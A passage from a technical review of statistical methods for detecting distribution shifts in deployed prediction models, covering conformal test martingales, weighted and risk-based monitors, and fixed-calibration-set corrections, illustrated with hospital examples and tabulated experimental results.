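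For label shift, Vovk gives every observation the average score of its class and computes ordinary conformal p-values from these averages. Each observation then has a label p-value and a label-conditional p-value, and if the data are exchangeable, all these p-values are independent. The proof again works backwards. Given the bag of the first n observations, the nth label is random, which makes the label p-value uniform. Given that label as well, the nth observation is equally likely to be any member of the bag that has it, so the label-conditional p-value is uniform too. A hospital can therefore run one martingale on each stream of p-values and multiply their values, and the product is a test martingale for exchangeability.

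On the USPS digits, the ordinary martingale ended above 10¹⁸. The label-conditional martingale ended at about 10¹⁰ and started growing only in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The label martingale ended higher than the ordinary one, so Vovk concluded that label shift alone could explain the failure of exchangeability.

However, the way the evidence divides between the two kinds of shift depends on the score. When Vovk used only the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the evidence for a change in P(X | Y) grew and the evidence for label shift shrank. Multiplying the best martingale of each kind gave 5.16 × 10⁴³, but he chose that pair after seeing the results. He also used the same random seed for both streams, although the theorem requires independent random numbers. He expected this to make little difference.

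The method can also raise an alarm when a model's predictions remain correct. If a hospital's patients become older but the risk of sepsis at each age stays the same, P(Y | X) doesn't change. But septic patients are now older too, so P(X | Y) changes and the label-conditional martingale can grow.

### Shifts that do no harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, objected to raising an alarm whenever exchangeability fails. They argued that users care about a model's performance, and that unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense. They thought the important distinction was between harmful and benign shifts, whether in the inputs or the labels.

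They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane, each forming a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. In one example, the centres are 4 apart and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The best classifier for the old proportions misclassifies about 2% of points before the change and 3% after it. In another example, the centres are only 2 apart, so the clouds overlap more. The best classifier for a class 1 share of 25% has an error rate of about 13%, which doubles to 26% if the share rises to 75% but drops to 9% if the share falls to 10%.

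Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test a different null hypothesis,

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε.

R_S is the model's risk, or expected loss, on the source distribution that the calibration data came from. R_T is its risk on the deployed data, and ε is the increase in risk the user will tolerate. The loss can be any bounded measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Their test compares two confidence bounds. From labelled source data, it computes an upper bound on R_S that is too low with probability at most δ_S. As deployed labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on R_T, and the probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ_T. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε. If the null hypothesis is true, this can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

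The example with overlapping clouds used 1,000 labelled source points, which put the upper bound on the source error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the error rate after deployment must pass roughly 20% before the test raises an alarm. A rise from 13% to 19% would exceed the tolerance, but the test would probably never detect it. More source data would narrow the gap between the upper bound and the observed rate.

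If the deployed distribution keeps changing, R_T becomes the average risk since deployment began, so a long good record can hide a recent rise in risk. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on its first 1,000 patients and 20% after that. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the null hypothesis stays true until another 1,000 patients have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a change detector that starts a new test at every observation, which avoids this problem but allows occasional false alarms.

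Their image experiments show that it is hard to guess which changes are harmful. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then blurred the images, drew zigzags across them, or moved and distorted the digits. Only moving and distorting the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points, although this change arguably looked the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to small photographs. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced the coverage of the prediction sets by more than 5 percentage points.

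### CTMs that missed harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested CTMs on the overlapping clouds, with 50 runs of each scenario. Their score was 1 minus the total probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one, so here a low score indicated a strange observation. The error rates in the table are for the classifier that is best when class 1 makes up 25% of the data.

| Share of class 1 in the stream | Error rate | Behaviour of the CTMs |
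|---|---|---|
| 75% from the start | 26% | No detection |
| 25% for 100 observations, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | Only a small fraction detected the change |
| 10% to 45%, rising 5 points every 75 observations | 9% to 18% | Low power |
| 50% to 85%, at the same pace | 19% to 29% | Much the same as for 10% to 45% |
| 10% to 90%, rising 20 points every 150 observations | 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

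The failure in the first row comes from leaving out the calibration data, because a stream with a 75% share throughout is IID. The 100 source observations in the second row helped only briefly, because once 300 shifted observations had joined the comparison set, they made up three quarters of it. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the shifted distribution as becoming the "new normal", and Liu and colleagues call this effect test-time contamination. The CTMs would have been more likely to detect the shift with 1,000 calibration observations, as in the wine experiments.

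The two slow drifts are stronger evidence for the objection. The share of class 1 rises by 35 points in both, but the average error rate is about 13% in one, the same as on the source data, and 24% in the other. The CTMs behave alike because a CTM measures how far a stream has moved from its own past, and the two streams move equally far. The harmful drift would have been easier to detect with calibration data in which class 1 had a 25% share, because it would then have begun with a jump to 50%, but an alarm would still not have indicated the error rate.

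The risk test measures the error rate directly, so it needs labels from the deployed data. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the labels to arrive late, in batches, or for only some observations.

### Giving past patients different weights

Prinster and colleagues responded to the problem of unnecessary alarms in 2025 with *WATCH*, which keeps the conformal p-value but lets the null hypothesis include an expected shift. An ordinary conformal p-value gives each of the n+1 scores a weight of 1/(n+1). The weighted version is

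p = Σ wᵢ·[1 if sᵢ > sₙ₊₁, u if sᵢ = sₙ₊₁, 0 if sᵢ < sₙ₊₁],

with weights that add up to 1. Given the bag, the correct wᵢ is the probability that zᵢ was the observation that came last:

wᵢ = (sum of f over all orders that end with zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orders).

If the data are exchangeable, all (n+1)! orders have the same f, and n! of them end with zᵢ. So wᵢ = n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1), which gives the ordinary conformal p-value. Under any other null hypothesis that determines the weights, the p-value is uniform by the same argument as in the unweighted case.

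In covariate shift, the inputs have density f_X before the change and g_X after it, while P(Y | X) stays the same. Take n calibration observations from before the change and one new observation from after it. If zᵢ came last, the joint density is the product of all n+1 old densities, multiplied by the density ratio r(xᵢ) = g_X(xᵢ)/f_X(xᵢ). The product is the same for every order and cancels, which leaves

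wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / [r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ₊₁)].

Suppose the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 40%. The ratio is then 40/10 = 4 for patients over 80 and 60/90 = 2/3 for everyone else. In a bag of 100 patients that includes the new one and has 10 patients over 80, the ratios add up to 10 × 4 + 90 × 2/3 = 100. Dividing each ratio by this total gives a weight of 0.04 to each patient over 80 and about 0.007 to each younger one. If four calibration patients score higher than the new patient, and all five are over 80, the conservative p-value is 5/100 = 0.05 without weights and 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 with them. The new patient's score is unusual among mostly younger patients but ordinary in a population where 40% are over 80.

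A hospital has to estimate the ratio, and *WATCH* does this by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a patient's input an 80% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Because the ratio is estimated, the null hypothesis is that P(Y | X) has not changed and that the estimated ratio is correct. The weighted martingale, a test martingale that bets on weighted p-values, tests both claims together.

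*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) explains that rejection in such a test shows that at least one of the two claims is false, but failure to reject confirms neither. For example, if a model used to predict 5 units too high for every patient and now predicts 5 units too low, P(Y | X) has changed but the absolute residuals have not.

The result also depends on how the ratio is estimated. In one of Prinster and colleagues' simulations, logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new, and the weighted martingale raised an alarm. With a neural network as the classifier, the same shift caused no alarm. An estimated ratio is never exactly right, so the null hypothesis is, strictly, already false when monitoring begins. With enough data, estimation error alone could cause an alarm.

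### Naming the cause with a second martingale

*WATCH* also runs an ordinary CTM on the inputs alone, with a score based on the distance to the nearest neighbour. The main martingale weights all observations equally until this input martingale passes a set threshold. *WATCH* then begins to estimate the density ratio and uses it to update the main martingale's weights. Together, the results of the two martingales suggest a cause.

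| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift detected |
| High | Low | Covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

A covariate shift is too extreme to correct by reweighting when the calibration set has few or no patients like the new ones. For example, a hospital that has never treated children can't correct for their arrival by reweighting its adult patients. If a new patient's own weight reaches α, the conformal prediction set includes every label and is useless to the doctor. *WATCH* lowers the p-value in such cases so that the alarm comes sooner. The false alarm guarantee requires uniformly distributed p-values, and this adjustment makes them non-uniform.

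The diagnosis assumes that only one kind of shift has happened. In Michigan in 2020, both the patients and the meaning of a fever changed, which could raise both martingales and lead to a diagnosis of extreme covariate shift. Pure label shift can produce the same result, because a change in the proportion of septic patients alters both P(X) and P(Y | X). A low input martingale is weak evidence that the inputs are unchanged, since the nearest-neighbour score may have little power to detect a change.

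Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which has 33,005 records and 107 features. They trained a model on a third of the data, used another third for calibration, and drew a stream of 3,000 observations from the rest. After the first 500 observations, they sampled younger and better-educated people more often. The coverage of ordinary prediction sets, averaged over 200 runs, rose above its 90% target, so the shift did no harm by this measure. The ordinary CTM still raised an alarm, but the weighted martingale did not. The weighted prediction intervals also became narrower while keeping their coverage close to 90%.

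They also brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. With no corruption, neither martingale raised an alarm. With the mildest corruption and more than half of the images left clean, only the ordinary CTM raised one. At level 3 of 5, with 40% clean images, the weighted martingale grew but stayed below its threshold, and at level 5, with 30% clean, it raised an alarm. These curves average only five runs. Across all types of corruption at the mildest level, weighting reduced the unnecessary alarms to about a third. The weighted method had an advantage in these image experiments because the researchers had mixed corrupted images into its validation data to improve the estimated weights.

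Unlike the risk test, neither martingale lets the user choose a tolerance. The weighted martingale can even raise an alarm because coverage is too high, if the weights fail to correct for the change. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) introduces a tolerance for the inputs, where the user specifies in advance which features may shift and by how much, and the test rejects only if the shift exceeds those limits. This tolerance applies to the size of the covariate shift, so a hospital still has to decide how large a shift its model can withstand.

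### How fair the speed comparison is

To compare detection speed, Prinster and colleagues simulated harmful concept shifts by changing the labels in a way that depended on the inputs, starting 100 observations after deployment. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. All the methods monitored neural networks, and the risk methods tracked how often weighted prediction sets missed the true label.

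| Data | Ordinary CTM | Weighted martingale | Risk test | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 115 | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 192 | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The first three methods control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which the researchers set at 1% for each. The other two only limit how often false alarms occur, with an average run length of 20,000. The risk test had a tolerance of zero, which gives it the best chance of a quick alarm, so the comparison is fair in these respects.

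But the methods test for different things. The risk test checks whether prediction sets miss more often than before, using only whether each one missed. The martingales use the full ranking and can reject because of any change in it. They are faster as a result, but they can also raise alarms over harmless shifts, as the ordinary CTM did in MEPS. An experiment in which every shift is harmful cannot show this drawback.

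In the table, weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection, since the ordinary CTM is as quick as the weighted martingale. Among the methods that allow occasional false alarms, most of the advantage in detection speed disappears, and on the bicycle data the risk change detector detects the shift as quickly. However, it takes much longer to run because it keeps a separate test going from every starting point. In a similar experiment on MEPS, it took about 82 seconds, compared with 0.7 for weighted Shiryaev–Roberts. The risk methods also need an extra labelled sample to estimate the original risk.

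### The correction to *WATCH*

A test martingale needs p-values that are independent as well as uniform. The first four versions of *WATCH* stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. The fifth version withdrew this theorem and gave a counterexample with three observations.

Each observation is 0 or 1 and serves as its own score. The first two are independent tosses of a fair coin. The third equals the second if the first two differ, and is another fair toss if they are equal. The table gives the range over which each p-value is uniform for every possible sequence.

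| Sequence | Probability | Second p-value | Third p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Averaged over the six sequences, each p-value is exactly uniform. A second p-value below 1/2 rules out the sequence 1, 0, 0 and raises the probability of 0, 1, 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. The third p-value then falls below 1/3 with probability 11/24 instead of 1/3, and its average is 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who bets only after a second p-value below 1/2, using the betting function 1.5 − p, multiplies her money by 1.5 − 5/12 = 13/12 on average. She expects to gain 8.3% even though the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

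The corrected theorem adds a condition that Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency, which means that the next observation may depend on which values have occurred but not on their order. The counterexample violates this condition because the sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 contain the same values but lead to different third values. Under the covariate-shift null hypothesis, the observations are independent, so the condition holds and the experiments are unaffected. The researchers say that reviewing the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 led them to the error.

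*WATCH* also departs from the theorem once it starts adapting, because it then stops adding new observations to the calibration set. All later p-values depend on the same calibration data, and the theorem applies directly only to the first. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing new calibration data for every test point, which few hospitals could do. Otherwise the null hypothesis must also include the assumption that the calibration scores match their true distribution exactly, which is only approximately true even when the calibration set is large.

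### Measuring harm with few labels

The risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas works slowly when labels are scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones that another model produces. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

average synthetic loss on unlabelled data + average of (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled data.

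Suppose a sepsis model, scored against synthetic labels, has an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled patients. On 100 labelled patients, its error rate is 15% against the synthetic labels and 20% against the true ones. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%. The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the synthetic labels are. Purely unsupervised methods, which use no true labels after deployment, need assumptions about the synthetic labels or the model that are hard to check.

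Good synthetic labels make the estimate less variable, so the lower bound on the risk can rise sooner. But subtracting one loss from another widens the estimate's range. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimate lies between −1 and 2, and the confidence bound has to allow for this. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the synthetic losses by a number η, which they adjust according to how well past synthetic losses matched the true ones. The range is then −η to 1 + η. The alarm comes sooner only if the reduction in variance outweighs the wider range.

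The main experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled observations at each time step. They added increasing noise to images and, separately, gave a small language model harder questions.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

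An unsupervised method raised no alarm in the image experiment. The new method saved about 40 true labels in that experiment and 30 in the question experiment, but generated more than 11,000 and 7,000 synthetic ones. That could be worthwhile where each true label needs a doctor's judgement and synthetic labels cost almost nothing. The quality of the synthetic labels also mattered. In the question experiment, the average alarm came at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from a much smaller model.

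These times are for a permitted false alarm probability of 25%. A hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer with either method. The guarantee also requires the labelled observations to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Patients whose blood a hospital cultures are sicker than the rest, so if it obtains reliable sepsis labels only for them, the correction calculated from those labels may be wrong for everyone else. To avoid this, the hospital would need to choose some patients at random and have doctors review their records.

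## Comparing many new points with one fixed calibration set, from 2021

CTMs add each new patient to the comparison set, which keeps the p-values independent but weakens the evidence after a shift. Since 2021, researchers have studied comparing all new patients with one fixed calibration set instead, and have found ways to correct for the dependence this creates between p-values.

### How much depends on the calibration set

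Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients with distinct scores and flags a new patient when p ≤ 0.05. This happens exactly when the new patient scores above the fifth-highest calibration score, so that score is the cut-off for every later patient. If the calibration set happens to contain few high scores, the cut-off is too low, and the hospital will flag too many ordinary patients for as long as it uses that set.

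Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, restate an earlier result that describes this variation exactly. Given the calibration set, the false alarm rate at threshold α is a random draw from the distribution

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

This follows from replacing each calibration score with the probability that an ordinary patient's score exceeds it, which gives 99 independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The false alarm rate is the fifth smallest of these, so it follows Beta(5, 95).

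The mean of Beta(5, 95) is exactly 5%, as guaranteed, but the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. About 90% of sets give a rate between 2% and 9%, and one in 40 gives a rate above 10%. Among 1,000 new patients from an unchanged population, one hospital might get 20 small p-values and another might get 90. With 999 calibration patients, 90% of sets give a rate between roughly 4% and 6%. The relative spread is proportional to 1/√(nα), so it is larger for small thresholds.

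The usual guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets. Calibration-conditional validity applies to the particular set in use. A marginal guarantee may be enough for a regulator who looks at many hospitals, but a hospital that will use one set for years has reason to want a calibration-conditional one.

### Batches of new patients

Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary patients, any two conformal p-values from the same calibration set have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). With 100 calibration patients, this is about 0.01. In a batch of 300 new patients, these small correlations add up over 44,850 pairs, so the variance of the sum of the p-values is 1 + 299/102 ≈ 3.9 times what it would be if they were independent.

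Fisher's combination test is a standard way to test whether a whole batch is ordinary. It rejects when −2(log p₁ + … + log p_m) is too large for m independent p-values. Applied to conformal p-values, it rejects too often. If both sets are large and there are γ new patients for each calibration patient, the false alarm rate is approximately

1 − Φ(z / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve N(0,1) to the left of x, and z is 1.645 for a test at 5%. With equal numbers of old and new patients the rate is 12%, and with three times as many new ones it is 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets it is then at least 72%. The test can be repaired by dividing the statistic's distance from its expected value, 2m, by √(1 + γ) before comparing it with the usual critical value.

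The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works despite the dependence between the p-values. It decides which patients in a batch to flag as outliers while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of ordinary patients among those flagged. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k patients with the smallest values. For α = 0.1 and p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.80, the thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so it flags three patients.

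Earlier statisticians had shown that the procedure still works under a kind of positive dependence in which a larger p-value for one ordinary patient makes larger p-values for the others more likely. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are dependent in this way. Roughly, a bad calibration set produces many false flags at once, but the share of false flags in a batch cannot exceed 1, so a cluster of them distorts the average share less than it distorts Fisher's sum.

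If no patient in the batch is an outlier, every flag is false, so the probability that the procedure flags anyone is at most α. The procedure can therefore also test a whole batch for a shift, but it has little power when the calibration set is small. With 99 calibration patients, 100 new ones and α = 0.05, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure flags nobody at that level unless at least 20 new patients outscore the entire calibration set.

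### Correcting for an unlucky set

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. To give an individual hospital a guarantee that covers its own calibration set with high probability, Bates and colleagues enlarge the p-values. They choose numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n at once. A p-value of i/(n + 1) becomes bᵢ. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the new p-values are valid at every threshold. They are also independent given the calibration set, so a hospital can use them in Fisher's test or any other procedure that requires independence.

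With 1,000 calibration patients and δ = 0.1, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible value, 0.001, to 0.0046. A simpler correction, which adds the same amount to every p-value, would raise 0.001 to about 0.04. The increases are larger when the calibration set is small. With 99 patients, the first version raises 0.01 to 0.045 and 0.02 to 0.058, so a test at 0.05 could reject only if the new patient scored higher than all 99.

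### Outliers that are already in the calibration set

A calibration set may itself contain unnoticed outliers, such as fraudulent transactions in a collection that is supposed to be legitimate. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that this usually makes the test too cautious. With n₀ ordinary points and n₁ outliers in the set, they prove that the false alarm rate for an ordinary new point is at most

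α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − E[F₁]),

where F₁ is the share of those outliers that score no higher than the test's cut-off. If most of the outliers score above the cut-off, the bound is below α. Suppose there are 949 ordinary points and 50 outliers, and every outlier scores higher than every ordinary point. At a threshold of 0.1 the false alarm rate is then 50/950, or 5.3%. If the outliers have unusually low scores, the false alarm rate can instead rise above α.

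Deleting the highest scores without checking them is a poor remedy because it also deletes ordinary points. Bashari and colleagues propose having a person check the 50 highest scores and deleting only the confirmed outliers. They compared the options on six image collections, with photographs from CIFAR-10 as ordinary points and other images as outliers. The table shows the results for calibration sets with 5% outliers and a target false alarm rate of 1%.

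| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate | Detection rate, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Delete the top 5% of scores | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the top 50, delete confirmed outliers | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Check 50 random points, keep only the ordinary ones | 0% | 0 |
| Delete every outlier (not possible in practice) | 0.9% | 1.96 |

The fourth method fails because 50 points cannot produce a p-value of 0.01.

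A hospital that wants to detect a shift rather than individual outliers should usually keep unusual patients in its calibration set. If 5% of both calibration and new patients have a rare condition, the two groups are exchangeable. Removing such patients only from the calibration set would create a difference that the test might report as a shift.

### Test-time contamination

Test-time contamination occurs when shifted patients join a growing comparison set and dilute it, which quickly weakens the evidence of a shift. Suppose 100 calibration scores follow N(0,1) and all new scores follow N(2,1). A new patient's p-value averages 0.08 when computed against the calibration patients alone. The average rises to 0.29 after 100 shifted patients have joined the set, 0.39 after 300, and 0.46 after 900, close to the 0.5 expected with no shift.

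Keeping the calibration set fixed stops the averages from drifting, but an ordinary CTM will then eventually raise false alarms. With 99 calibration patients, the long-run average p-value of ordinary new patients typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 because the set is finite. A bettor who learns the direction of this error can profit from it. With the best bet, her wealth would reach 20 after about 600 patients even though nothing had changed. With 1,000 calibration patients, the typical error is about 0.009, and the same false alarm would take about 6,000 patients. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to avoid both these false alarms and the masking of real shifts that occurs when the calibration set grows.

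### Taxing each bet

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the calibration set fixed and charge the bettor for the error it may contain. Let v be the share of calibration scores that are no higher than the new one, so that v is near 1 for a patient with an unusually high score. If the hospital knew the true distribution of scores, it could use the exact probability F of a score no higher than the new one, which averages exactly 1/2 when nothing has changed. A classical inequality, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, limits the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, v and F differ by at most

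ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

for every possible score. The conditional CTM multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + κ·[η(v − 1/2) − |η|ε], with κ = 1/(1/2 + ε).

The bettor chooses η between −1 and 1 before each patient, positive if she expects high scores and negative if she expects low ones. The last term, which Liu and colleagues call a tax, is deducted whatever happens. If the inequality holds for the calibration set, the average of v under the null hypothesis is within ε of 1/2, so her expected gain from the first term is at most |η|ε, which the tax cancels.

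With 1,000 calibration patients and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.039. If the bettor chooses η = 0.5, a new patient who scores higher than 90% of the calibration set raises the bettor's wealth by 34%, and a patient in the middle lowers it by 3.6%. After a shift to N(1,1), v averages 0.76, which is far enough from 0.5 for the bettor's wealth to grow steadily. But if the mean shifts by less than about 0.14 standard deviations, the tax exceeds the expected winnings, and no constant bet is profitable on average, no matter how long the stream is.

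Shaer and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any fixed shift whose effect on v exceeds the tax. If the effect exceeds the tax by Δ, the expected delay in detecting a shift that occurs at the start is of order (1/Δ²)·ln(1/(αΔ)). They knew of no earlier result of this kind for CTMs. In their simulations with 1,000 calibration points, the conditional CTM detected immediate, delayed and gradual shifts faster than an ordinary CTM.

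They also tried it on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, using the entropy of an image classifier's output as the score. With 500 or more clean images for calibration, it outperformed the ordinary CTM, but not with 100. With 100, ε is 0.12, and on the subtlest group of corruptions, 9 of its 150 runs raised no alarm in 37,500 images, compared with 4 for the ordinary CTM.

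### The exact odds of the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the dependence exactly. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and each new score falls into one of them. If nothing has changed and there are no ties, the tth new score falls into gap j with probability

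(1 + count) / (n + t),

where the count is the number of earlier new scores in that gap.

The formula follows from the independence of online ranks. Before the tth new patient arrives, there are n + t − 1 scores, which divide the line into n + t intervals. Under exchangeability, the next score is equally likely to fall into each interval, whatever the order of the earlier scores. A gap starts as one interval, and each new score that falls in it adds another, so it contains 1 + count intervals. Kuang and Xia assume IID data and instead prove the formula by treating the probabilities of the gaps as unknown and updating them after each patient.

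Three calibration patients have scores of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.35, and three new patients all score above 0.35. The table shows a bettor who always puts 70% of her money on the top gap, above 0.35, and 10% on each of the other three. Her return is the share she put on the gap where the new score fell, divided by that gap's probability.

| New patient | Probability of each lower gap | Probability of the top gap | Return | Wealth | Wealth if every gap had probability 1/4 |
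|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Second | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1.75 | 4.90 | 7.84 |
| Third | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1.40 | 6.86 | 21.95 |

The bettor in the last column wrongly treats the comparisons as independent, and their wealth passes 20 after three patients. But under the null hypothesis this outcome has probability 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20, the same as whenever three new patients outrank three old ones. This outcome alone accounts for the entire 5% false-alarm probability allowed, and other sequences would cause more false alarms later. With the correct probabilities the game is fair, so the wealth is a test martingale, which Kuang and Xia call a predictive rank martingale.

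The correlation that Bates and colleagues found also follows from the formula. The second new patient lands in the same gap as the first with probability 2/(n + 2) and in each other gap with probability 1/(n + 2). This is the same as copying the first patient's gap with probability 1/(n + 2) and otherwise choosing at random among all the gaps.

To choose bets, Kuang and Xia give each gap a value, subtract the value expected under the formula, and bet on the sign of the difference. An algorithm adjusts the size and direction of the bet after each patient. Their order bet uses the value v − 1/2, which is high for high scores. Their dispersion bet uses |2v − 1| − 1/2, which is high at both ends and low in the middle. A third version splits the money equally between the two.

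Later patients provide less evidence here even though the calibration set is fixed. In the table, a third patient in the top gap is no longer surprising, because the first two suggest that the calibration set may simply have lacked high scores. After a shift, the expected payoff before the bettor chooses her stake is proportional to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it has about halved by the time there are as many new patients as old ones. Since growth depends roughly on the square of this payoff, an endless stream of new patients provides about as much evidence as n patients would if the payoff did not shrink.

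### What the experiments found

Kuang and Xia repeated Shaer and colleagues' simulations, using 1,000 runs per setting, 1,000 calibration scores from N(0,1) and α = 0.05. The table shows how many observations after the change it took for 80% of runs to raise an alarm, excluding runs with a false alarm before the change.

| Change | Order bet | Order and dispersion | Conditional CTM | Ordinary CTM |
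|---|---|---|---|---|
| To N(1,1) at the start | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| To N(2,1) at the start | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| To N(2,1) at observation 200 | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| To N(2,1) at observation 4,000 | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Mean rises by 0.015 per observation | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |

With this much calibration data, the choice of method matters little for an early shift, but the methods differ much more when the calibration set is small. Kuang and Xia tested small sets on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C, again using entropy as the score. They calibrated on 20, 30 or 50 clean images and then monitored 5,000 images with the most severe corruption. They did 150 runs for each calibration set size, and the table shows when 80% of the runs had raised an alarm.

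| Clean images | Order bet | Order and dispersion | Conditional CTM | Ordinary CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | Not within 5,000 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 94 | 40 |

The correction ε explains the third result column. In this experiment δ was 0.05, which makes ε 0.30 with 20 images, 0.25 with 30 and 0.19 with 50. The average of v can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5, so with 20 images ε cancels most of the difference that even an extreme shift could produce.

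Like the Simple Jumper, bets on the mean miss changes that leave the average of v at 0.5, such as a move from N(0,1) to N(0,1.5²). Kuang and Xia tested this change and two others that keep the variance the same but alter the shape of the distribution, using 1,000 calibration scores each time. After 1,000 observations, the order bet and both CTMs had detected almost none of these changes, while the dispersion bet, alone or combined with the order bet, had detected nearly all of them. The combination needs a few extra observations to detect a change in the mean, which seems reasonable when nobody knows what the shift will look like.

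### Shifts that come late

Every method in the first table took much longer when the shift came after 4,000 observations. For the conditional CTM, the tax is one cause, because it adds to the wealth lost during quiet periods. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a constant bet, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. With 1,000 calibration patients and a shift to N(1,1), each ordinary patient can reduce the wealth by about as much as 0.17 shifted patients increase it, so making up for 4,000 ordinary patients can take about 700 shifted ones. The conditional CTM does better because it reduces its bets during quiet periods and sets the smallest ones to zero. But the hospital has to choose the cut-off for small bets, and a good choice depends on when the shift will come.

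Liu and colleagues treat the bet as an investment. For a positive η, the taxed bet gives the same return as keeping a share 1 − η of the money in cash and putting η into an asset that pays the return of the boldest upward bet. A negative η uses a second asset for downward bets. They can therefore use the universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover introduced in 1991. It spreads money over all fixed divisions between the assets and lets the successful ones grow. After t rounds it has at least 1/(2t + 1) of the wealth of the best division, a factor that matters little when wealth grows exponentially.

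To prepare for a late shift, they start a new universal portfolio at every observation. All of them share the initial unit of money, and each holds its part in cash until its turn. The portfolio that starts at observation s receives

ln 2 · [1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)].

These amounts fall about as slowly as they can while still adding up to 1. The first portfolio gets 0.37, and the one that starts at observation 4,001 gets about 2.5 millionths, which isn't taxed until then. To reach 20 on its own, the first must grow 54-fold and the later one about 8-million-fold. Since winnings compound, the later one takes only about four times as long at the same growth rate. Unlike in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, no new money is added later, so the guarantee covers the whole life of the monitor.

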